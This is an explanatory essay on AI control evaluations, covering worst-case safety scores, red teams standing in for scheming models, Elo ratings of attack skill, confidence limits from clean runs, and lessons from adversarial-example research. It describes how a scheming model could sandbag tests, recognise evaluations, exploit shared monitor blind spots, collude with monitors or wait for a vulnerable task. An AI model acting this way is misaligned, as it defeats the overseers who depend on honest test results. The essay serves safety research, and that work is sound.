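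The principle allows some secrets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against deliberate attack, gives two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by using the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, but a system's design usually meets neither, because it is slow to replace and the system's behaviour reveals parts of it.

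An AI model could learn about its safeguards in several ways. Redwood Research notes that the model's training data may include news reports and papers about the safeguards, and that a company may teach the model about its internal systems to make it more useful. The model may also notice some safeguards in operation, or guess which ones a sensible company would use. The comparison with the Kremlin is imperfect because a developer has much more control over what information reaches its model than the United States had over what reached Moscow.

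Evaluators go further and assume that the model picks the best strategy available to it. This can be unrealistic. In one study, according to Redwood Research, finding the attacker's best plan took so much numerical computation that it was absurd to imagine a model doing it in its head. The researchers kept the assumption because they knew of no other that was as principled. The assumption also makes it much harder for developers to fool themselves, or mislead a regulator, by arguing that "our model wouldn't think of that".

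These conservative assumptions make the evaluation undervalue cheap safeguards that work only against less capable schemers. In its post, Redwood Research recommends the assumptions for only about half of control research. Redwood has also become less enthusiastic about them because AI companies now seem unlikely to publish the kind of clear safety argument they were meant to support.

Game theorists study the same order of moves in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a defender with too few guards spreads them over several targets, and an attacker observes the pattern before choosing where to strike. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models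 to plan patrols. Game theorists call these models "security games" too, although they involve no cryptography.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely see the whole plan. They treat the assumption that attackers do see it as cautious, reasoning that a plan that survives exposure is likely to do well when attackers see less. *Games for AI Control* (Griffin, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) formalises the red-team exercise as a partially observable stochastic game, in which chance plays a part and the players see only some of what happens.

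### Worst-case safety

Let P be a protocol and A a class of attack policies. The worst-case safety of P is

S(P) = the minimum, over all a in A, of Pr[no unacceptable outcome when the model follows a under P]

The probability covers a fixed period of use and includes every random choice the model and the protocol make. If A is infinite, a greatest lower bound replaces the minimum. The quantity 1 − S(P) is the best chance of winning that any attacker in A has. It corresponds to the advantage in a signature game, where an attacker facing an ideal system would never win.

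The score depends on A as well as on P. Adding attack policies to A can lower the minimum but never raise it, so "this protocol is 97% safe" means little unless we know which attack policies A contains. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about the harm rates that AI developers report. Changing the attack procedure, scoring rule, assumed threat or sampling method can change the reported rate even when the model stays the same.

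Suppose a blue team has two protocols, P and Q, and a red team has three attacks. The entries are made-up probabilities that no unacceptable outcome occurs:

| Protocol | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Q is the safer protocol, even though the averages are equal and P does better against two of the three attacks. A schemer that knows the design will choose Attack 3 against either protocol, and it will succeed 20% of the time against P but only 9% of the time against Q.

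If the red team never thinks of Attack 3, the worst result for P becomes 0.97 and the worst for Q becomes 0.92, so P appears safer. A developer who trusts these scores will choose P and expect a failure rate of at most 3%, but a schemer that finds Attack 3 would succeed almost seven times as often.

### An upper limit on safety

A red team only ever tries some of the attacks in A. Let T be the set it tries, and let Ŝ(P) be the lowest score in that set. The most damaging attack in T also belongs to A, so the minimum over A can't be higher than the minimum over T:

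S(P) ≤ Ŝ(P)

The measured score is therefore at least as high as the true one if the evaluators know each probability exactly. With a limited number of runs, a measurement can be too high or too low by chance.

A proof supplies a limit from the other side. If a theorem shows that no attacker in A can win with probability greater than ε, then

1 − ε ≤ S(P) ≤ Ŝ(P)

Carlini and colleagues describe the same two limits for machine-learning systems. Attacks designed for a particular defence give an upper limit on its robustness, and a correct proof gives a lower limit.

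Bad results from a red team are therefore more conclusive than good ones. If a developer requires a worst-case safety of at least 0.90, Attack 3 is enough to show that P fails, however many other attacks are unsuccessful. A score of 0.97 shows only that nobody has yet found an attack that brings P below the requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that, in red-teaming generally, a risk is not necessarily low because red-teamers failed to find it. The outcome can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they run.

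Comparing protocols doesn't cancel the error, because the red team may overlook more against one protocol than another. In the example, missing Attack 3 inflates P's score by 0.17 and Q's by only 0.01. Developers who choose the protocol with the highest measured score will tend to favour protocols whose weaknesses the red team missed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for image classifiers and similar systems. Known attacks are a manageable substitute for the true worst case, but a designer who optimises against them may end up with a system that resists only those attacks.

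Korbak's safety case seems to contradict this. It claims that the probability of an AI agent leaking a company's secrets is at most 1%. The evidence is the red team's success rate, which Korbak uses as an upper bound on the risk. But this rate, 1 − Ŝ(P), can only equal or understate the worst-case risk, 1 − S(P).

The two statements are compatible because they concern different attackers. S(P) describes the best attacker in the whole class, whereas Korbak's claim is about the model that the company will actually use. Let m be the policy that this model would follow if it were scheming. If m is in A and does no more damage than the red team's best attack, then

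S(P) ≤ Ŝ(P) ≤ Pr[no unacceptable outcome when the model follows m under P]

The measured score then overstates P's safety against the worst conceivable attacker in A, but equals or understates its safety against the real model. If the red team has missed Attack 3 and the model would miss it too, P is at least 97% safe in use. If the model would find Attack 3, P is 80% safe.

Korbak therefore rests the bound on three further claims: the developer uses the same safeguards it tested, the red team is as effective as a real schemer, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the trial to full use. Balesni and colleagues, in their work on safety cases, know of no reliable way to demonstrate the claim about the red team. The claim about extrapolation is also hard to support if the test environment differs from the real one, as Olmo and colleagues say it usually does.

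### When randomising helps

A blue team can sometimes improve its guaranteed score by leaving part of the design to chance. Suppose two protocols, R1 and R2, have opposite weaknesses:

| Protocol | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Even mixture | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the blue team commits to either protocol, the attacker picks the attack that works against it and holds the score to 0.6. If the blue team instead tosses a fair coin to choose between them, and the attacker can't see the result, each attack faces the protocol it works against only half the time. The score then averages (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 whichever attack the attacker picks.

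No other mixture guarantees as much. If the blue team uses R1 with probability p, the scores against the two attacks are 0.6 + 0.4p and 1.0 − 0.4p. At p = 0.7 the scores are 0.88 and 0.72, and the attacker, who knows p, chooses the attack that gives 0.72. The lower score is highest when the two are equal, at p = 0.5.

The attacker can't force the score below 0.8, but can keep it from rising above 0.8 by choosing evenly between the two attacks. This is an example of the minimax theorem, which Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) state in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* for two players with directly opposed interests. If both sides may randomise, the highest score the defender can guarantee equals the lowest score to which the attacker can hold the defender. Announcing the probabilities first therefore doesn't lower the score the blue team can guarantee, whereas announcing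 a single protocol lowers it by 0.2.

Something similar holds for some patrol problems even if the attacker's gain is not exactly the defender's loss. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) says it is enough that any guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any smaller part of the group. Any patrol plan that is best for a defender who must commit first is then also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once, so the defender doesn't have to find out whether the attacker has been watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that the order can still change what the attacker should do.

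The coin toss is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness as a secret if the defender draws it afresh each time and the attacker knows the probabilities. If the blue team tossed the coin once and kept the result for a year, the model might work out from experience which protocol it was under, and the guarantee would then fall back to 0.6.

### What the proof would need

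Control research has no reduction like the one for ElGamal encryption. Such a reduction would show that any model able to defeat a control protocol more than, say, 1% of the time could be used to solve some well-studied problem. This is hard to prove partly because a reduction has to reproduce everything the attacker sees, and nobody can write down exactly how a human reviewer or a large neural network will respond. Researchers also have no agreed hard problem to reduce to. People have spent centuries trying to recognise squares modulo N, but nobody has comparable experience of how hard it is to deceive a particular set of reviewers.

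Without a reduction, the argument depends on judgement. In the Redwood Research commentary *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, one of Korbak's co-authors recalls thinking of a control evaluation as a box that takes in a red team, a protocol and some computing power and produces a reliable bound on risk. Working through the details changed the co-author's mind. Evaluators must decide, for example, which test tasks resemble real opportunities for harm, and they may have no way to simulate an attack that unfolds over a long time.

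Cryptographers also have a security parameter that the defender can raise. For the box in Shoup's example, each extra bit in the strings halves the bound on the adversary's advantage. Lengthening the strings from 128 to 256 bits lowers the bound from 2^−49 to 2^−177 for an adversary who asks 2^40 questions.

Adding checks to a control protocol helps less when the checks miss the same attacks. If each check misses one attack in ten and the misses are independent, three checks together miss one in a thousand. But if all three have the same blind spot, together they still miss one in ten, and an attacker who knows the blind spot gets through every time. Checks that use AI models may also fail together because of collusion, which is worse than a shared blind spot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a misaligned monitor could collude with the model it is supposed to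 watch.

The closest thing to a security parameter may be how long a model can work, and how freely it can communicate, before its overseers intervene. According to the commentary on the safety case, such limits are extremely important, and tighter ones should make a model easier to control. A developer can tighten them step by step, but has no formula for how much each step reduces the attacker's chance of winning.

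The third missing part is an agreed adversary class. Cryptographers can agree on whether a program belongs to the class by counting its steps, but there is no such unit for skill at evading safeguards. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* instead proposes a series of AI control levels, ranging from models that can't scheme competently to models that scheme far better than any human. In Korbak's talk, the level determines what the red team may do. For the least capable schemers, it may only instruct the model, but at higher levels it may train the model to attack. Korbak wants the red team to be slightly stronger than the model, so that developers don't add protections against attacks the model could never carry out.

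A member of Korbak's audience objected that AI models have uneven abilities, so a model weaker than the red team overall might still find an attack the red team would never reach. Korbak agreed, and said that the red team's search should be more or less exhaustive. Uneven abilities also weaken the case for a single scale, since one model might belong at different levels for different skills. The "green team" in *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* would have the same trouble deciding which attacks to veto as too advanced. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research problems, includes the question of how to make safety mechanisms robust to actions that nobody knew the model could take.

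### Why safety competes with usefulness

Cryptographers require a scheme to work correctly before they ask whether it is secure. The syntax in Rogaway's definition of authenticated encryption requires that decrypting an encrypted message with the same key return the original message. A program that replaced every message with zeros would keep secrets perfectly, but it would not be an encryption scheme, so nobody would need to compare it with one. Designers still make trade-offs over speed and message length, but they don't increase secrecy by losing some of the messages.

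A control evaluation has to score usefulness separately, with the model doing its ordinary work instead of following an attack policy. Shlegeris plots safety against usefulness, and measures usefulness relative to not using the untrusted model.

A developer might set a minimum level of safety and choose the most useful protocol that meets it. Suppose the minimum is 0.90, and the model can complete 90% of its legitimate work under P and 70% under Q. If the red team has found all three attacks, only Q qualifies. If the red team has missed Attack 3, both qualify, and the developer's preference for usefulness leads it to choose P, whose true worst-case safety is 0.80.

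The conflict arises because a protocol can't distinguish an honest model from a scheming one with certainty. Both have the same access, and they may behave identically until the scheming one attacks. Any check that sometimes stops the schemer may therefore also stop or delay honest work that looks similar. An encryption scheme can avoid this conflict because only the receiver has the key, so the receiver can read the whole message while an eavesdropper learns nothing.

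Mattsson and colleagues prove a related result about a different game. An AI gives public advice to a defender and an attacker, and can't tell them apart. The two have directly opposed interests and limited computing power, and the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender. Apart from certain exceptional games, if the advice always lets the defender work out the best defence, it also lets the attacker work out the best attack. The theorem assumes that the defender has no secret key that the attacker lacks. In a second version, where the players lack information instead of computing power, there are some games in which the AI can help only the defender by revealing part of what it knows. So there is no general law that every gain in safety reduces usefulness, and a better protocol may improve both.

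UK AISI lists as an open question how best to trade some of an AI model's usefulness for a lower chance of harm. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do can do best by paying the worker a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. UK AISI asks what arrangement would be best for an employer using an AI model, without that assumption.

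## Can a red team stand in for a scheming model?

A control evaluation measures how often a red team defeats a protocol. The result is a cautious estimate of the risk from a scheming model only if the red team is at least as good at defeating the protocol as the model would be.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends control evaluations to US defence, intelligence and standards bodies. It calls for evidence that this condition holds and that the safeguards are likely to work at least as well in real use as in the test. Balesni and colleagues set a slightly stricter condition, that the red team is more capable than the model. They know of no reliable way to demonstrate this, and they think it unclear whether any red team could meet the condition against a sufficiently capable system.

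### The red team's advantages

In 2024 Balesni and colleagues thought it plausible that red teams were better at attacking than the models they stood in for. A red team can retry failed attacks and read the company's security procedures. It may also use tools that the model lacks, such as a search engine, and get help from weaker AI systems that the company trusts.

How much of this advantage remains depends on the job the company gives the model. A model working as a software engineer inside the company may well have a search engine, and may come across security documents while working. Balesni and colleagues add in a footnote that some protocols could leave failed attempts unnoticed for a long time, which would let the model retry too. They suggest keeping safeguard details secret and preventing separate copies of a model from pooling what they learn.

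The red team's advantages also have to make up for any shortfall in skill. When Balesni and colleagues wrote, the best public AI agents could do tasks that take a person up to about 30 minutes, and models have become much better since. Extra attempts do little to help an attacker who lacks the necessary idea. Someone with a thousand tries at a mathematical proof will still fail if it depends on a trick that never occurs to them.

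Human skill isn't improving nearly as fast. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found, across more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models, that attacks succeed much less often when the target is the more capable model. Attackers of fixed ability, such as people, may therefore become ineffective. This result carries over only loosely to control, because the study tested attempts to make a model misbehave, while a control red team attacks the safeguards around a model. The study also found that more capable models make better attackers, which suggests that red teams should use them. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model trained for red-teaming substantially outperformed human red-teamers on tasks held back from its training.

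A red team that uses AI models can improve as fast as they do. However, the weaker models that a company trusts may not be good enough at attacking, and the most skilled attacker available may be the model under suspicion.

### When the model hides its ability

Using the suspect model as the attacker doesn't guarantee a fair test, because a schemer has a reason to attack badly. If its attacks fail during the evaluation, the developer will conclude that the safeguards are strong and may give the model more freedom.

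Elicitation means getting a model to show the full extent of an ability during a test, and a model that deliberately underperforms is said to be sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises what UK AISI knew about sandbagging at the end of 2025. Models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a model that sandbags well looks like one that can't do the task. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game, a contest between two sides, that evaluated ten methods for telling such models apart.

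Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. A developer can show that the model is unable to sandbag, monitor it for signs that it intends to, or train it in a way that prevents sandbagging.

An argument from incapacity will stop working as models improve. Monitoring is easiest when a model has to write out its reasoning in plain language. Balesni and colleagues (2024) considered it significantly harder if the model can disguise that reasoning, and impossible if the model can plan without writing anything down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

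The main proposal for preventing deliberate underperformance is to train the model on examples of the best possible performance on exactly the same kind of tasks as those in the test. A model that does well in training should then find it very hard to feign incompetence on the test. This argument is strongest for short questions with one answer. In a task with many steps, the model's own earlier steps gradually lead it into situations unlike the training examples. It might detect the difference and start underperforming again, and Balesni and colleagues say nobody knows whether advanced models could do this.

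The training examples also have to suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that can solve physics problems by deriving an exact answer or by running a simulation, but is much better at simulation. If all the examples use derivations, the model will switch to derivations and appear weaker than it is.

The examples must also come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it weren't sandbagging. This condition is a particular problem for control evaluations because the red team would need examples of attacks as good as the model's best, and a red team that had them would already be a match for the model. Trainers could reward successful attacks instead of supplying examples, but this can't reinforce the model's best attack if the model never tries it.

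Developers can also look for sandbagging in the trend across models. If they test models at regular steps of general ability and a larger model suddenly does worse than a smaller one on a dangerous task, they have reason to investigate. This works if the ability needed for the task normally grows smoothly and the earlier models were not sandbagging.

### Can attack skill be measured?

If attackers had ratings, as chess players do, a developer could check whether the red team's was higher than the model's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built ratings of this kind for AI models. They had models play games in which an attacker tries to thwart oversight and a defender tries to stop it. Each model received one rating as an attacker and another as a defender, fitted to the results of games between all the pairs. They used the Elo system from chess.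 If the attacker's rating is A and the defender's is D, the defender should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((A − D)/400))

Equal ratings give both sides an even chance. A defender rated 400 points below the attacker should win one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at any game to stay flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then to rise in a straight line, and finally to level off when further ability no longer helps. A toddler loses every game of chess, for instance, while two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. A simple counting game followed this pattern. In the four oversight games, general ability helped attackers and defenders to different degrees:

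| Game | Side that gained more from general ability | Predicted success of defenders who start 400 points behind in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | Defender | 13.5% |
| Debate before a judge | Defender | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| A war game about an AI trying to escape | Defender | 9.4% |

The predictions assume that the defenders use the best number of steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by random guessing.

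General ability is therefore a poor guide to attacking skill. A red team can't show that it attacks as well as the model by citing an overall score, since the same gain in general ability may help a lot in one contest and not at all in another. It would have to compare its results with the model's in the contest that matters. If both attack the same safeguards, and the red team succeeds in 20% of runs and the model in 10%, the red team is about 140 points stronger by the Elo formula.

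That would be useful evidence about a model known to be trying its hardest. For a suspected schemer, the 10% might only reflect how much effort it chose to make. A single rating also mixes different skills. In the programming game, more capable attackers won more often because more of their programs worked as the rules required. Defenders were no worse at spotting the flaws in the programs that worked.

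Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are much simpler than real oversight, and that they prompted models to deceive instead of training them to. They suggest trying the method in control evaluations next.

### What a clean record proves

Even a highly skilled red team can make only a limited number of attempts. Suppose it runs one attack policy 300 times, independently, and the protocol holds every time. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% when p = 1% and smaller when p is higher. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 1% per run.

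For n clean runs the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists know the shortcut as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that nobody observed during a drug's trials, because a side effect that didn't appear may still exist. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed for three limits:

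| Clean runs | 95% upper limit per run | Failures in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

Each limit applies only to the attack policy tested. If a red team tries 20 policies with 300 clean runs each, the limit for the worst of the 20 is still about 1%. If it instead divides 300 clean runs among the 20 policies, each gets 15 and the limit rises to 18%. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between testing a few policies thoroughly and testing many superficially.

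A red team can't learn about an attack it never tries by doing more runs. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, held the tasks and safeguards fixed and found that one monitor missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of harmful behaviour, depending only on how much the attack policy had been optimised. An evaluator who tested only the policy that gave the 0.5% figure could have collected thousands of runs and reported a precise miss rate that was about 40 times too low for a better attacker.

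Kaur offers a way to include the strength of the attack in the calculation. Kaur writes about tests that try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model, but the reasoning also applies to protocols. Suppose an attack would succeed in 90% of runs against an unsafe protocol and in 10% against a safe one. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely if the protocol is safe, so a single failure cuts the odds that the protocol is unsafe to a ninth. If the attack would instead succeed in 85% of runs against a safe protocol, even five failures in a row are weaker evidence of safety than that single failure. If it would succeed equally often against both, its results provide no evidence about whether the protocol is safe.

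If an attack rarely succeeds even against an unsafe protocol, its failure provides very little evidence that a protocol is safe. Kaur calculates that 520 clean trials would reduce the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter. A better attack can therefore provide more evidence than thousands of extra runs. But somebody has to estimate how often the attack would succeed against an unsafe protocol, and nobody has the data to do this for a capable schemer's attacks.

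The evaluator also needs a reliable way to recognise a successful attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how errors by the judge, the person or program that scores each attempt, distort the result. If the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, then a true success rate α produces an expected score of

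tα + f(1 − α)

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about the two systems. Judge errors also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If the judge detects only half of the successful attacks, 300 runs with none reported give an upper limit of about 2% on the success rate, instead of 1%.

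### The unit of play

An attack that succeeds in 1% of runs would succeed, on average, 100 times in 10,000 runs. So "a 1% failure rate" could describe a fairly safe protocol or a hopeless one, depending on whether the 1% refers to a single task, a day's work or the whole time the company uses the model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons of attack methods that ignore this difference. In one, a method counted as successful if any of 392 attempts worked, while the other had only one attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of working per attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. They liken this to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year survival rate.

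Ruling out data theft over a long period of use requires a very large number of test runs. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance that data is stolen over 10,000 runs, and assumes that the model attacks in every run. The chance of theft per run must then stay below one in ten million, and showing this at 95% confidence would take about 30 million test runs without a theft.

A schemer that attacked in every run would probably be caught, though, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt count that as a win for the blue team. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it first, and suppose that otherwise nothing happens and the model tries again. If the developer shuts the model down at the first catch, the chance that the model ever succeeds is s/(s + c). With s = 1%, this is about 2% if c = 50% and 50% if c = 1%, so an evaluation that reports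 only the 1% success rate can't distinguish between the two cases.

The formula assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed on every run. If an attack always works on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, it succeeds in 1% of randomly chosen runs. But a model that could recognise the vulnerable tasks would wait for one and succeed at the first attempt.

It also matters whether the agent loses its progress when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests that divide a dangerous task into stages and start the AI agent afresh at each one. In their example, the agent fails all ten of its tries at each of four stages. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before this record no longer supports a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1%. The answer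 is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if it keeps its progress. Each try at a single stage counts as one attempt.

Averages over attempts aren't enough for these calculations. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden factor that makes every attempt in a campaign succeed or every attempt fail. If the factor is favourable with probability r, an agent that has to pass two stages succeeds with probability r, whereas independent attempts would give r². With r = 1%, the true risk is a hundred times higher than the risk calculated by assuming independence. A control evaluation could have the same problem if a model either knows a weakness in the protocol or doesn't, because its attacks would then tend to succeed or fail together.

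### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that runs in the test resemble runs in use. *R-BED* states this as a condition of its limits. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version the transport assumption, which requires that an agent's chance of success at each stage in real use, whatever has happened so far, is no higher than its chance in the test. They point out that the test itself does not check this assumption.

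Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a reason for doubt that extra runs don't remove. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that one decision. Three hundred clean runs may then provide little more information than a few.

Control evaluations avoid part of this problem, since the attack policy makes the model misbehave whether or not it recognises the test. But a schemer that recognises the test can sandbag, both in its attacks and on the earlier tests the company uses to decide whether to treat it as untrusted. Usefulness scores can also be misleading, since a model could work hard during the trial and then quietly do worse work on, say, safety research.

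The human defenders may also behave differently in a test. Reviewers who expect an exercise are likely to be more alert than reviewers who have seen nothing suspicious for months. Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks for as long as a system is in use, both to keep reviewers attentive and to check whether the safeguards have deteriorated. More realistic tests should also reduce this problem for models, but Balesni and colleagues expect the gap between tests and real use to grow as AI systems take on more complex work.

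Evaluation awareness has already affected how outsiders judge a developer's evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review its report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the alignment assessment, whose results it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It asked for deeper investigation of both evaluation awareness and hidden reasoning. The concern has persisted with later models. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, AISI found in December that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

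METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use provides far more runs than any evaluation and gives a model less reason to suspect a test. The lack of a major incident is good evidence against frequent or careless misbehaviour, but a scheming model could also have behaved well while waiting for a better opportunity.

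## What happened when machine learning judged its defences by attacking them?

Machine-learning researchers had been judging defences by attacking them for ten years before Redwood Research proposed control evaluations. They were trying to protect image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In a well-known case, a model labels a photograph "tabby cat" with 88% confidence and, after such a change, "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

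Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, reviewed the results in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers at the Vienna Alignment Workshop on 21 July 2024. Carlini said that nobody is really going to trick a model into labelling a cat as guacamole, but that the problem was a simple test of whether anyone could make a model behave well in the worst case. Any five-year-old can do the task, he said, yet the field had made very limited progress on it after ten years and almost 10,000 papers.

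### A precise game and an automatic attack

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as frogs, ships and trucks. For each picture, the usual game has four steps:

1. The defender publishes a trained classifier, f.
2. The attacker receives f, a picture x and its correct label y.
3. The attacker chooses a change δ that alters no colour value by more than 8/255 of its full range.
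4. The attacker wins if f(x + δ) ≠ y.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is generally infeasible. Researchers therefore run attacks and report the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly, which equals or overstates the true figure.

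The attack reuses the method that trained the classifier. During training, a program calculates how each of the model's internal numbers affects its error, then adjusts those numbers to reduce the error. This calculation gives the gradient. An attacker calculates instead how each colour value in the picture affects the error, and adjusts the picture to increase it. The standard version repeats the step

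x_{k+1} = Proj(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

Here L measures the error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the picture, and α is the size of each step. Proj brings any value that has moved too far back within the allowed limit. Anyone who can train a model can therefore attack it. As a security researcher, Carlini found this surprising, because no such calculation finds the bugs in ordinary software.

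### Why the defenders' own tests misled

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but had not proved it for any of them. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

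A defence obfuscates gradients if it makes the attacker's gradient calculation useless without removing the adversarial examples. For example, it might round the colour values, so that a tiny adjustment has no measurable effect. Harmful changes still exist within the permitted distance, but the usual search can't find them, so a designer who runs only that search will report a high score.

One of the seven defences resized each picture by a random amount before classifying it. The classifier still got 32.8% of pictures right under its designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack on a wider range of random choices as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero with an attack that averaged the gradient over the random choices.

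They recommended that every defence face an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Almost no papers included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recently published defences again, they substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

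Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because those papers described the attack that finally worked but not how anyone had found it. Their own paper therefore describes their work on each defence from the first reading onwards, including their initial guesses. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated.

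Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a better picture of the typical error. They retested more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. For 13 of the models, the drop was more than ten percentage points. The original papers therefore overstated robustness in almost every case, but most of the defences still gave some protection.

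Even a designer with good attacks can overstate a defence's robustness by combining the results wrongly. Suppose attack A succeeds on 30 of 100 pictures, attack B succeeds on 40, and both succeed on 10 of the same pictures. Reporting only the better attack gives a robust accuracy of 60%. But an attacker who can choose between A and B for each picture succeeds on 60, so the robust accuracy is 40%. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each picture before averaging.

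### Checklists, standard attacks and a leaderboard

In response, Carlini and colleagues turned their 2019 guide into a checklist of common mistakes, but warned that following it blindly would probably do more harm than good. Researchers also began to release their code, which saved attackers a great deal of work. The team that tested the nine ICLR defences had spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. By 2020 all thirteen teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues tested had published their code or supplied it on request.

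Some of the most useful checks test the attack instead of the defence. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always win, and loosening the limit should never make attacks less successful. Athalye and colleagues explain that if an attack breaks either rule, it is not working properly, so its failure to beat a defence is no evidence that the defence is strong.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no adjustment for each new defence, and presented it as the minimum test any defence should pass. Croce and colleagues then used it to run RobustBench, a public leaderboard that retests each model independently of its designers. They excluded defences that use randomness, give zero gradients or run a search each time they classify a picture, because no standard attack measures these reliably. They acknowledged that these exclusions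 could bias the leaderboard. The software also flags results that look unreliable, and anyone may submit a stronger attack.

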